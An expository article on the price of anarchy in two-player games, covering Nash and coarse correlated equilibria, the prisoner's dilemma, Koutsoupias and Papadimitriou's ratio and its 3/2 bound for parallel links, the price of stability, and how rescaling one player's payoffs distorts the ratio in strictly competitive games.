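# The price of anarchy in two-player competitive games: how the ratio is defined and when it stays bounded

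## Two-player games, equilibrium and the social optimum

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on other people's decisions, such as choosing a route to work or bidding at an auction. The price of anarchy is a number that compares the worst outcome in which nobody wants to change their choice alone with the best outcome that a planner in charge of everyone could arrange. With only two players, small tables are enough to define both outcomes.

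### Payoff tables and Nash equilibrium

A two-player game consists of a list of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every pair of strategies. For example, two ice-cream sellers, Ann and Bob, each park a van at either the beach or the station. A day's trade is worth 6 at the beach and 4 at the station, and if both vans are in the same place, they split the trade there. Ann picks the row, Bob picks the column, and Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

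| | Bob: beach | Bob: station |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: beach** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann: station** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

In other games the numbers are costs, such as minutes of delay, and the players want them small. Nothing else changes.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumed that each player acts independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. The sellers' game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one van is at the beach and the other is at the station. With Ann at the beach and Bob at the station, Ann would drop from 6 to 2 by moving and Bob from 4 to 3, so both stay. The same reasoning applies with their places swapped. If both vans are at the beach, either seller could earn 4 instead of 3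 by driving to the station. If both are at the station, either could earn 6 instead of 2 by driving to the beach.

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. In that game, two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails and reveal them together. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
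| **Even: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would have done better by turning the coin over, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Even is willing to randomise only when these are equal, at q = 1/2. The same calculation for Odd shows that Even must also show heads with probability 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each then has an expected payoff of zero. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

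The sellers' game also has a mixed equilibrium. If Bob goes to the beach with probability q, Ann expects to earn 6 − 3q there and 2 + 2q at the station. These are equal when q = 4/5. When both sellers choose the beach with this probability, they are both there on 64% of days on average, and each earns an average of 3.6, which is less than either earns in either pure equilibrium. A single game can therefore have both good and bad equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach.

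### Players who learn and players who move in turn

Players who adjust to one another day after day may never reach a Nash equilibrium. One obstacle is computational. As Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains, under standard assumptions no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to get there quickly either. What such rules do reach is a looser condition. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over outcomes that no player would leave for a fixed action chosen in advance. In symbols, for Ann and every fixed action a′,

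E[u(a, b)] ≥ E[u(a′, b)],

where u is Ann's payoff, the pair (a, b) comes from the joint distribution, and the same holds for Bob. ("Coarse" separates it from the stricter correlated equilibrium, in which a player must also have no reason to deviate after learning which action the draw has assigned to her.)

Suppose the sellers swap places every day and each averages 5. If Ann had parked at the beach every day while Bob kept alternating, she would have averaged 4.5. At the station every day, she would have averaged 3. Neither fixed choice beats alternating, so alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game, because two sellers who randomised independently would sometimes choose the same place.

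A learning player's regret is the gap between her average payoff and what the best single action would have earned on average in hindsight. Hartline shows that neither player has regret if and only if the record of play, read as a distribution over outcomes, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player can easily keep regret low with exponential weights, a standard method that makes an action more likely the more it would have paid so far. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and n rounds, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For a seller with two sites and payoffs up to 6, that is about 0.1 a day after 10,000 days, as long as she can see what each site would have paid. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so, as Roughgarden (2014) points out in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, the worst case over this larger set is at least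 as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium.

In other games, the players take turns, and the second sees what the first has done. The usual concept for these games is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to any earlier move. To find it, we start from the last move. If Ann parks first and takes the beach, Bob's best reply is the station (4 against 3), and Ann gets 6. If she takes the station, Bob takes the beach and she gets 4. So she takes the beach, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is 6 for Ann and 4 for Bob.

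Some Nash equilibria are not subgame perfect because they rely on threats that a player would not carry out. Bob might announce that he will park at the beach whatever Ann does. If she believes him, she goes to the station, and neither then gains by changing strategy. But if Ann's van were already at the beach, Bob would lose by carrying out his threat, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos argue in *The Curse of Simultaneity* (2012) that many real interactions should be modelled as sequential games, since simultaneous moves are often hard or impossible to arrange. They also note that the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique whenever no player's table contains two equal payoffs.

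### Scoring an outcome for everyone

A social objective scores each outcome for everyone counted, and the social optimum is the outcome with the best score, whether or not the players would choose it. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, single out two objectives. The utilitarian objective is the sum of the players' payoffs (or costs), and the egalitarian objective is the payoff (or cost) of the worst-off player.

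The equilibrium and the social optimum can differ. For example, suppose an established firm decides whether to invest in its product, and a newcomer decides whether to enter that firm's market or stay in a small one of its own.

| | Newcomer: stay out | Newcomer: enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Established firm: invest** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |
| **Established firm: do not invest** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 |

Total payoff is highest, at 10, when the established firm invests and the newcomer stays out. The worse-off firm's payoff is highest, at 4, when the established firm invests and the newcomer enters. The established firm gets a higher payoff from investing whatever the newcomer does, and the newcomer gets a higher payoff from entering whatever the established firm does, so the only equilibrium is invest and enter. This same outcome is optimal by the egalitarian score but not by the utilitarian score, because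 its total payoff is 8 rather than 10.

How bad an equilibrium is depends on the objective used to measure it, and papers have used different objectives. In *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied traffic over parallel links and measured an outcome by the expected load on the busiest link. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Roughgarden and Tardos used the sum of everyone's travel time.

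Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for both players. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable at all. A weaker test that avoids this assumption is to call an outcome Pareto-inefficient if some other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Roughgarden and Tardos consider this the right test when payoffs only record preferences, and reserve numerical objectives for games in which payoffs represent something concrete, such as money or delay.

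### The prisoner's dilemma

An equilibrium can fail all of these tests. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and each can confess or keep silent. The numbers are years in prison, so lower is better.

| | B: silent | B: confess |
|---|---|---|
| **A: silent** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **A: confess** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps silent, A serves 1 year by confessing and 2 by keeping silent. If B confesses, A serves 4 years by confessing and 5 by keeping silent. A therefore does better by confessing whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both confess and serve 4 years each, 8 in all. If both kept silent, they would serve 2 years each, 4 in all. At equilibrium, both the total and the longest sentence are twice the optimum. The equilibrium is also Pareto-inefficient, because both suspects would prefer mutual silence. Even though both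 know this, mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either one would gain by confessing.

The prisoner's dilemma is about as old as the theory of equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form one hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the prison story to explain it to an audience of psychologists. One of the small examples in Nash's 1951 paper has the same structure without the story. Both players could get 1, but each gets −1 at the only equilibrium.

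By the 1980s, game theorists widely accepted that equilibria are generally inefficient. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, called this part of the field's "folklore" and set out to prove it rigorously; the journal version (1986) became the standard reference. For games given by payoff tables, his theorem covers almost every choice of payoffs, meaning an open and dense set of them. These games have finitely many equilibria, and in any Pareto-efficient equilibrium at least one player uses a pure strategy. An equilibrium in which both players randomise is therefore almost always Pareto-inefficient. In the sellers' mixed equilibrium, for example, each gets 3.6, although another outcome would give them 6 and 4. Matching pennies is an exception because one player's gain is always the other's loss, but almost any small change to its payoffs would make its mixed equilibrium inefficient.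 The theorem allows pure equilibria to be either efficient, like the sellers' in the tables above, or inefficient, like the prisoners'.

Dubey's result distinguishes efficient equilibria from inefficient ones but does not measure how much the players lose. The price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, measures that loss.

### What "competitive" covers

In ordinary speech, two players compete when each wants what the other wants, but game theory defines the extreme case more narrowly. A game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as in matching pennies, and constant-sum if they always add up to the same number, as when two firms divide a fixed market of 10. Subtracting 5 from each firm's payoff makes the market game zero-sum without changing how anyone should play. A game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their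 strategies, either neither payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that every such game becomes zero-sum when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable positive constant and a second constant is added, although writers had often treated strictly competitive games as a broader class. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), who generalised the result, trace the observation back to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

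Two-player zero-sum games simplify the relation between learning and Nash equilibrium. In any coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game, the frequencies with which each player uses each strategy form a Nash equilibrium. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium…* (2023) gives a short proof. The price of anarchy is harder to apply, because the players' total payoff is the same in every outcome and so cannot rank one above another.

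The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), turned attention away from games like chess. According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, he stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting interests with common ones. Ann and Bob both want the beach, but neither wants to be there with the other. Two drivers on the same road slow each other down, and if a second road is empty, both lose time and no one benefits. Two firms that spend heavily on advertising may end up with the same market shares as before, each having paid for the advertising. This is an example of the prisoner's dilemma. If two bidders at an auction push the price up to the full value of the item, the winner gains nothing and the extra money goes to the seller.

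## How Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined the ratio

The computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou presented their measure in March 1999 at a conference in Trier, Germany. They had the internet in mind, where users and service providers act in their own interest and no authority steers traffic towards an outcome such as the lowest total delay. They wanted to know how much performance a network loses as a result. Numerical experiments from 1995 had produced equilibria more than 20% worse than the optimum. Experiments cannot rule out worse cases that nobody has tried, so Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou looked for a limit they could prove.

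They called their measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in a 2001 paper, and other researchers soon preferred it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou also used it in the 2009 journal version of their work.

### A loss from lack of coordination

Computer scientists already used two ratios of this kind. Some problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers use a fast method that finds a fairly good answer. The method's approximation ratio is the cost of its answer divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case. Other problems require decisions without full information. For example, a taxi dispatcher must assign a car to each call without knowing where the next call will come from. The competitive ratio compares the dispatcher's cost with the cost to someone who knew every call in advance.

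Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou described the approximation ratio as measuring the loss from limited computing power and the competitive ratio as measuring the loss from limited information. They meant their own ratio to measure the loss from a lack of coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both prisoners know all the payoffs and can work out their best choices, yet both confess, although they would do better if they coordinated on staying silent.

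Earlier network researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, because they wanted to guide players to a good outcome without giving them orders. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure what a system loses when nobody guides the players. A low ratio therefore guarantees that every equilibrium is close to the optimum. As Roughgarden and Tardos put it, selfish behaviour does little harm in such a game, and a costly or impractical system of central control would bring little benefit.

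A single bad equilibrium among many good ones is enough to make the ratio large. A measure of the typical equilibrium would avoid this problem, but Roughgarden and Tardos wrote in 2007 that researchers had not yet found a definition that was both meaningful and possible to work with.

### The formula

Let C(s) be the social cost of an outcome s, for example the players' total delay. For a single game,

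price of anarchy = (highest C at any equilibrium) ÷ (lowest C at any outcome).

If the players randomise, C is the expected social cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players serve 8 years in total at the only equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 2.

In games with payoffs, the worst equilibrium is the one with the lowest welfare. Roughgarden and Tardos divide the equilibrium by the optimum for both costs and payoffs, so their ratio is at least 1 for costs and at most 1 for payoffs. Dividing the optimum by the equilibrium for payoffs makes the ratio at least 1 in both cases, and a larger ratio then always means a larger loss. The two ice-cream sellers together earn 10 at either pure equilibrium, which is the most they can earn, and 7.2 at the mixed equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/7.2, or about 1.39, if mixed equilibria count, and 1 if only pure equilibria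 count. Under Roughgarden and Tardos's convention, the 1.39 would be 0.72.

The objective must never be negative. If the optimal cost is zero, Roughgarden and Tardos set the ratio to 1 when the equilibrium cost is also zero and to infinity when it is positive.

The ratio does not depend on the unit, so the prisoners' ratio is 2 whether their sentences are measured in months or years. However, it changes when every cost rises by the same amount. If each prisoner already had 4 years to serve for another crime, the totals would be 16 and 12 and the ratio would fall to 4/3, although neither prisoner would have a reason to act differently. Some economists had measured the loss as a difference instead, which avoids this problem but depends on the unit.

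### The best equilibrium and the price of stability

The price of stability is the same ratio taken at the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named it in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (2004). They argued that a protocol, meaning a set of rules built into a network, usually proposes a route to each user, who can accept it or choose another. The protocol's designer should therefore propose the best outcome that nobody wants to leave, which is the best equilibrium. Researchers usually calculate the price of stability for pure equilibria only, because a mixed equilibrium is not a single outcome that a designer could propose.

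The price of anarchy can be much higher than the price of stability. Suppose two players both need a connection between the same two towns. One cable costs 1 and another costs 2, and players on the same cable split its cost. If both use the expensive cable, each pays 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap cable would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 2. Both using the cheap cable is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 and the price of stability is 1. Anshelevich and colleagues found that with k players and cables costing 1 and k, the price of anarchy is k.

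In other games of this type, even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Suppose player A could build a private cable for 1, player B could build one for 0.5, and the two could share a cable that costs 1.01. Sharing is optimal, and each would pay 0.505. But B saves a little by switching to the private cable, and A then switches too rather than pay 1.01 alone. The only equilibrium costs 1.5, so both the price of anarchy and the price of stability are 1.5/1.01, or about 1.49.

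Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability in these cost-sharing games is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k for k players, which is 3/2 for two. The argument for two players uses the potential of an outcome, which counts each cable at its cost if one player uses it, at 1.5 times its cost if both do, and at zero if neither does. A player who joins an empty cable pays its full cost, and a player who joins an occupied cable pays half. In both cases, the potential rises by the amount the player pays. When a player leaves a cable, the potential falls by the amount that player was paying for it. Any switch therefore changes the potential by exactly the change in that player's bill.

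Now start at the optimum and let the players switch, one at a time, whenever this saves them money. The potential falls with every switch, so the process must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. Because the potential of an outcome is at least its cost and at most 1.5 times its cost,

cost of the equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the optimum ≤ 1.5 × cost of the optimum.

Researchers also apply both prices to whole classes of games. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) defines the price of anarchy of a class as the supremum over its games, which is the smallest number that no game in the class exceeds. The definition uses a supremum because there may be no single worst game. In the example with private cables, the price of stability approaches 3/2 as the cost of the shared cable falls from 1.01 towards 1. At exactly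 1, B no longer gains by leaving, so sharing becomes an equilibrium and the price of stability drops to 1. No two-player game of this type reaches 3/2, because either the optimum is itself an equilibrium or the first switch makes the potential strictly smaller.

### Two players and two links

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou applied their ratio to a simple network of m parallel links from one origin to one destination. Each player chooses a link for their traffic, and everyone on a link has a delay equal to its total traffic. This is realistic if the link splits traffic into packets and sends one from each player in turn, so that all the players finish at about the same time. In real networks, delay rises faster than traffic, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou presented their model as a simplification. Their social objective was the expected traffic on the busiest link, which is also the expected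 longest delay of any player.

With two players, two identical links and one unit of traffic each, the delays are as follows.

| | B: link 1 | B: link 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: link 1** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A: link 2** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The players are at a pure equilibrium whenever they use different links, and the longest delay is then 1, which is optimal. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player picks a link by tossing a fair coin. They pick the same link half the time, so the expected longest delay is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3/2. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2 and the price of stability is 1.

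Now let the players have different amounts of traffic, w₁ ≥ w₂. If B uses link 1 with probability q, A expects a delay of w₁ + q·w₂ there and w₁ + (1 − q)·w₂ on link 2. These are equal only when q = 1/2, and the same calculation for B shows that A must also randomise equally. At this equilibrium the longest delay is w₁ + w₂ half the time and w₁ the other half, for an average of w₁ + w₂/2. The optimum is w₁. The price of anarchy is therefore

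1 + w₂/(2w₁).

It is 3/2 for equal loads and close to 1 when one player has nearly all the traffic.

Suppose instead that the social objective is the sum of the two delays. The total is w₁ + w₂ when the players use separate links and 2(w₁ + w₂) when they share one, because each then waits w₁ + w₂. The expected total delay in the mixed equilibrium is the average of these, which is 1.5 times the optimum for any loads. A third objective weights each player's delay by their traffic, which is reasonable if every packet matters equally. The price of anarchy is then 1 + w₁w₂/(w₁² + w₂²).

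| Loads | Longest delay | Sum of delays | Sum weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

The players and their equilibria are the same in all three columns. With loads of 10 and 1, a collision raises the longest delay only from 10 to 11, but it raises the light player's delay from 1 to 11, and the sum of delays includes that delay in full.

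With more players, the choice of objective can matter much more, even for the best equilibrium. In *Utilitarian Resource Assignment*, Berenbrink, Goldberg and colleagues studied pure equilibria of the same model with the sum of delays as the objective. They proved that for n players with loads between 1 and n², the price of stability, which is the ratio of the best equilibrium's total delay to the optimum, can be at least n/5. Suppose there are two identical links, two players have a load of n² each, and all the others have a load of 1. A planner could put the two heavy players on one link and the light players on the other, for a total delay of less than 5n². This is not an equilibrium, because either heavy player could nearly halve their delay by switching links. At any pure equilibrium the heavy players are on different links, so all n players wait at least n², and the total is at least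 n³. With 100 players, the price of stability is therefore at least 20. Berenbrink and colleagues note that if the objective is the longest delay, some equilibrium is always optimal.

### Why 3/2 holds for any number of players

The main theorem of the 1999 paper is that, on two identical links, the expected longest delay at an equilibrium is at most 3/2 times the optimum, for any number of players and any loads. Let W be the total traffic and OPT the optimum. Some link must carry at least half of the traffic, so W ≤ 2·OPT. No link can carry more than W, so the ratio is at most 2 whether or not the players are at equilibrium. Some link must also carry all of player i's traffic wᵢ, so wᵢ ≤ OPT. The proof has to use the equilibrium condition to lower the bound from 2 to 3/2.

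The obvious approach, working out every equilibrium and calculating its cost, leads to an expression that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou could not bound directly. Instead, they used two kinds of probability. The contribution probability qᵢ is the chance that player i is on the busiest link (if the links tie, link 1 counts as the busiest). The load on the busiest link is the sum of the loads of the players on it, so

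expected longest delay = the sum of qᵢwᵢ over all players.

The collision probability tᵢₖ is the chance that players i and k are on the same link. Two players can both be on the busiest link only if they collide. For any two events, the sum of their probabilities is at most 1 plus the probability that both happen, so

qᵢ + qₖ ≤ 1 + tᵢₖ.

The equilibrium condition limits how much of the others' traffic player i can expect to meet. This amount is the sum of tᵢₖwₖ over the other players k. If player i chose a link by tossing a fair coin, they would expect to meet exactly half of the others' traffic, because everyone else must be on one link or the other. At an equilibrium, no strategy gives player i a shorter expected delay than their own, and the coin toss is one of the available strategies. So

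sum of tᵢₖwₖ over the others ≤ ½(W − wᵢ).

Now pick any player i, multiply the inequality qᵢ + qₖ ≤ 1 + tᵢₖ by wₖ, and add up over all the other players. The right-hand side is at most (W − wᵢ) + ½(W − wᵢ), so

sum of (qᵢ + qₖ)wₖ over the others ≤ 3/2 × (W − wᵢ).

Moving the qᵢ terms to the right and adding player i's own contribution, qᵢwᵢ, to both sides gives

expected longest delay ≤ (3/2 − qᵢ)W + (2qᵢ − 3/2)wᵢ.

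If some player i has a contribution probability qᵢ of at least 3/4, neither bracket is negative, so we can replace W with its upper bound 2·OPT and wᵢ with its upper bound OPT. The right-hand side becomes (3 − 2qᵢ + 2qᵢ − 3/2)·OPT = 3/2·OPT. If every contribution probability is below 3/4, the expected longest delay is less than 3/4 of W, which is at most 3/2·OPT.

The example of two players with one unit each shows that the bound cannot be improved. The players choose the same link half the time, and when they do not, each is on link 1 half the time. Each player's contribution probability is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the expected longest delay is 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2.

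### Links of unequal speed

If the links have different speeds, the delay on a link is its traffic divided by its speed. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou gave the heavier player a load equal to the fast link's speed, s₂, and the lighter player a load equal to the slow link's speed, s₁. With speeds of 2 and 3, for example, the loads are 2 and 3, and the delays are as follows, with the heavier player's first.

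| | Light: slow link | Light: fast link |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy: slow link** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 0.67 |
| **Heavy: fast link** | 1, 1 | 1.67, 1.67 |

The optimum is 1, with the heavy player on the fast link and the light player on the slow one, and this is an equilibrium. The opposite arrangement is also an equilibrium, because the heavy player has a delay of 1.5 on the slow link but would have 1.67 after joining the light player on the fast one. In the mixed equilibrium, the heavy player takes the slow link with probability 4/15 and the light player takes it with probability 1/10. The expected longest delay is then slightly worse, at 1.6.

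The general formula follows from the fact that nobody in this game ever waits longer than the heavy player. The expected longest delay is therefore the heavy player's expected delay, which at the mixed equilibrium is the same on both links. On the fast link, that delay is 1, plus s₁/s₂ whenever the light player is there too. The heavy player is willing to randomise only if the light player is on the fast link with probability s₂²/(s₁(s₁ + s₂)). Multiplying this by s₁/s₂ gives the extra delay, so the ratio is

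1 + s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

With equal speeds the ratio is 3/2, and it rises as the fast link gets faster. But the light player's probability of choosing the fast link cannot exceed 1, which requires s₂² ≤ s₁² + s₁s₂. So s₂/s₁ can be at most the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. At that limit the price of anarchy is also the golden ratio, the light player always chooses the fast link, and the heavy player's delay is 1.618 on either link.

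With these loads, the price of anarchy falls back to 1 if the fast link gets any faster. For example, with speeds of 1 and 2, a heavy player on the slow link has a delay of 2 but would have a delay of 1.5 on the fast link, so the bad arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. A small improvement to one link can therefore remove a large inefficiency, but a smaller improvement that keeps the ratio of the speeds below the golden ratio makes the worst equilibrium worse relative to the optimum.

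Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the price of anarchy for two links of different speeds can be as high as the golden ratio, but they did not prove that it can't be higher. In 1999 they said they expected their proof of the 3/2 ratio for links of equal speed to extend to unequal speeds.

### Many links, and pure against mixed equilibria

With m players, m identical links and one unit of traffic each, the optimum is still 1, because each player can have their own link. If every player picks a link at random, nobody gains by changing, since each link has the same expected traffic from the other players. The expected longest delay is then the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when m balls are thrown at random into m bins. It is 3/2 for two links, 17/9 (about 1.89) for three and 2.125 for four. It grows without limit as m increases, though very slowly, in proportion to log m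 / log log m.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conjectured that this number is exactly the price of anarchy for m identical links, but in 1999 they proved only a much weaker upper bound, which grows roughly as the square root of m. By 2002, two groups had shown that the price of anarchy grows as log m / log log m.

Individual players do much better than this suggests. By the same coin-toss argument, a player who picks one of m identical links at random expects to meet 1/m of the others' traffic, so at any equilibrium each player's expected delay is at most (2 − 1/m) times the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos note that when each player has one unit of traffic, the price of anarchy for the sum of delays is exactly 2 − 1/m, which is always less than 2. The longest delay behaves differently because, with many links, some link is almost certain to be crowded, although any given player is unlikely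 to be on it.

Pure equilibria are also much better than mixed ones in this model. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture* (Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, 2005) collects the results for the longest delay.

| | Pure equilibria only | Mixed equilibria included |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical links** | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | grows as log m / log log m |
| **Links of different speeds** | grows as log m / log log m | grows as log m / log log log m |

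For two identical links, the ratio for pure equilibria is at most 4/3. Four players with loads of 2, 2, 1 and 1 can reach this bound. If the two heavy players use one link and the two light players use the other, the longest delay is 4. This is an equilibrium because a heavy player who moved would still have a delay of 4. The optimum puts one heavy and one light player on each link, which gives a longest delay of 3. With only two players, every pure equilibrium puts them on different links, which is optimal, so only equilibria in which players randomise can be worse than the optimum.

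How much the higher numbers matter depends on whether players would stay at a mixed equilibrium. On two identical links, if B starts to favour link 1 even slightly, A does best to use link 2 all the time, and B then does best to use link 1 all the time. Gairing and colleagues report that if players who are not randomising move one at a time to links that are better for them, they always end up at a pure equilibrium, and the longest delay never rises in the process. The pure figures are therefore the better guide for players who can see each other's choices and revise their own. Players who must choose simultaneously and without communicating cannot agree on who takes which link, so choosing at random is natural for them and the mixed figures apply.

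For two players on identical links, the worst equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that both players use every link with some probability. Gairing and several co-authors had conjectured that this holds for any number of players and links of any speed, whenever a fully mixed equilibrium exists. That would have made the worst equilibrium easy to find, because a fully mixed equilibrium is unique and has a simple formula. Fischer and Vöcking (2005) disproved the conjecture in *A Counterexample to the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium Conjecture*. Their example also undermined the known algorithms for estimating the price of anarchy over mixed equilibria, because they relied on the conjecture.

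## Whose welfare is counted when the players' interests are opposed

When two players choose between two identical links, both lose if they pick the same one, so a planner who keeps them apart helps both. In matching pennies, no planner can help both players, because whatever one wins the other loses. The price of anarchy can still be calculated for many games of this kind, but its meaning depends on whose payoffs the social objective includes and the units used to measure them.

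### Games with a fixed total

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always sum to zero, so the price of anarchy is 0/0, which counts as 1 by convention. If each player of matching pennies also gets a penny for taking part, the winner ends up with 2 and the loser with 0. The total is 2 in every outcome, so the price of anarchy is 2/2 = 1. The ratio is also 1 in any other constant-sum game with a positive total. In this version of matching pennies, the total would still be 2 if Even showed heads every time and Odd always won, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the players have chosen well.

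Each player also receives the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria that pay player 1 the amounts v and v′. At (x, y), player 1 cannot gain by switching to x′, so (x′, y) pays player 1 at most v. At (x′, y′), player 2 cannot gain by switching to y, and player 2's gain is player 1's loss, so (x′, y) pays player 1 at least v′. Therefore v′ ≤ v, and the same argument with the equilibria swapped gives v ≤ v′. Any objective that depends only on the two payoffs thus has the same price of anarchy and price of stability. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that equilibrium payoffs need not be unique in a generalisation to many players.

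The egalitarian objective can give a ratio above 1 even when the total is fixed. If two firms divide a market of 10, and the equilibrium split is 8 and 2 but another outcome splits it equally, the ratio is 5/2. This ratio measures inequality, though, and the larger firm would have to give up 3 to reach the equal split.

### Rescaling one player's payoffs

Strictly competitive games differ from zero-sum games only in that one player's payoffs may be rescaled and shifted by a constant, but rescaling alone can change the price of anarchy. For example, we can take matching pennies with payoffs of 2 and 0 and multiply Odd's payoffs by a number k of at least 1.

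| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2k |
| **Even: tails** | 0, 2k | 2, 0 |

Both players still toss fair coins at the only equilibrium. Even expects 1 and Odd expects k, for a total of 1 + k. The highest possible total is 2k, when the coins differ. The price of anarchy is therefore

2k/(1 + k),

which is 1 for k = 1, 1.5 for k = 3 and 1.98 for k = 100, and approaches 2 as k grows. Yet no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium. Odd's payoff is always 2k minus k times Even's payoff, even when the players randomise, so one can only rise if the other falls. The total is 2k − (k − 1) times Even's payoff, which means that the "social optimum" is simply the outcome in which Even always loses.

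If the players bet dollars but Odd's winnings are recorded in cents, the calculated price of anarchy is 1.98, whereas it is 1 when both players' payoffs are in dollars. The ratio is independent of the unit only if both players' payoffs are in the same unit.

The distortion can be much larger than 2. Suppose one player hides in one of n boxes and the other opens one box. The seeker gets 2k for finding the hider, and the hider gets 2 for escaping. At equilibrium both choose a box uniformly at random, so the seeker succeeds with probability 1/n and the ratio is kn/(k + n − 1). With ten boxes and k = 100 the ratio is about 9.2, and it approaches n as k grows. Here too, no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium.

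If the payoffs are real money and Odd actually stands to win more, the ratio measures what the players could gain from a deal with side payments. With k = 10, Odd expects 10 and Even expects 1. If Even agreed to lose every time in return for 5, Odd would win 20 and keep 15, so both would be better off. Their total would rise from 11 to 20, which gives the ratio of 20/11. If side payments are impossible, or if the payoffs only record preferences, there is no such gain.

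The selfishness level, defined by Apt and Schäfer in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, has the same problem. It is the smallest fraction of the total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes a social optimum a pure equilibrium. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves this fraction unchanged, but rescaling only Odd's payoffs changes it. At the optimum, Even loses and receives only the added fraction α of the total 2k. If Even turned the coin over, Even would win 2 and the total would be 2, so Even would receive 2 + 2α. Even therefore stays only if 2kα ≥ 2 + 2α, so the selfishness level is 1/(k − 1), which is 1/9 for k = 10 and 1/99 for k = 100.

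### What counts as strictly competitive

These conclusions hold only if the players' interests remain opposed when they randomise. Robert Aumann relied on this condition in a 1987 survey when he stated that suitable utility functions make the payoffs of any strictly competitive game sum to zero. He gave no proof, but Adler and colleagues later supplied two.

One proof starts by rescaling Even's winnings and Odd's losses so that both run from 0 to 1 over the cells of the table. Because the game is strictly competitive, the two numbers agree wherever either is 0 or 1. Suppose they disagree in some other cell, and take the cell with the largest gap. By mixing between a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 0, the players can reach a mixture that gives Even the same winnings as that cell. Odd must then be indifferent between the two as well, so the gap at the mixture must equal the largest gap. But the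 gap at the mixture is a weighted average over several cells, and it gives some weight to the cell worth 1, where the gap is zero. The average is therefore smaller than the largest gap, which is a contradiction, so the rescaled winnings and losses must be equal in every cell.

The proof requires the players to have opposed preferences over mixtures of outcomes. Khan and colleagues warn that when players rank all the pure outcomes in opposite ways, their preferences generally stop being opposed once they can randomise. Matching pennies with a truce added is an example.

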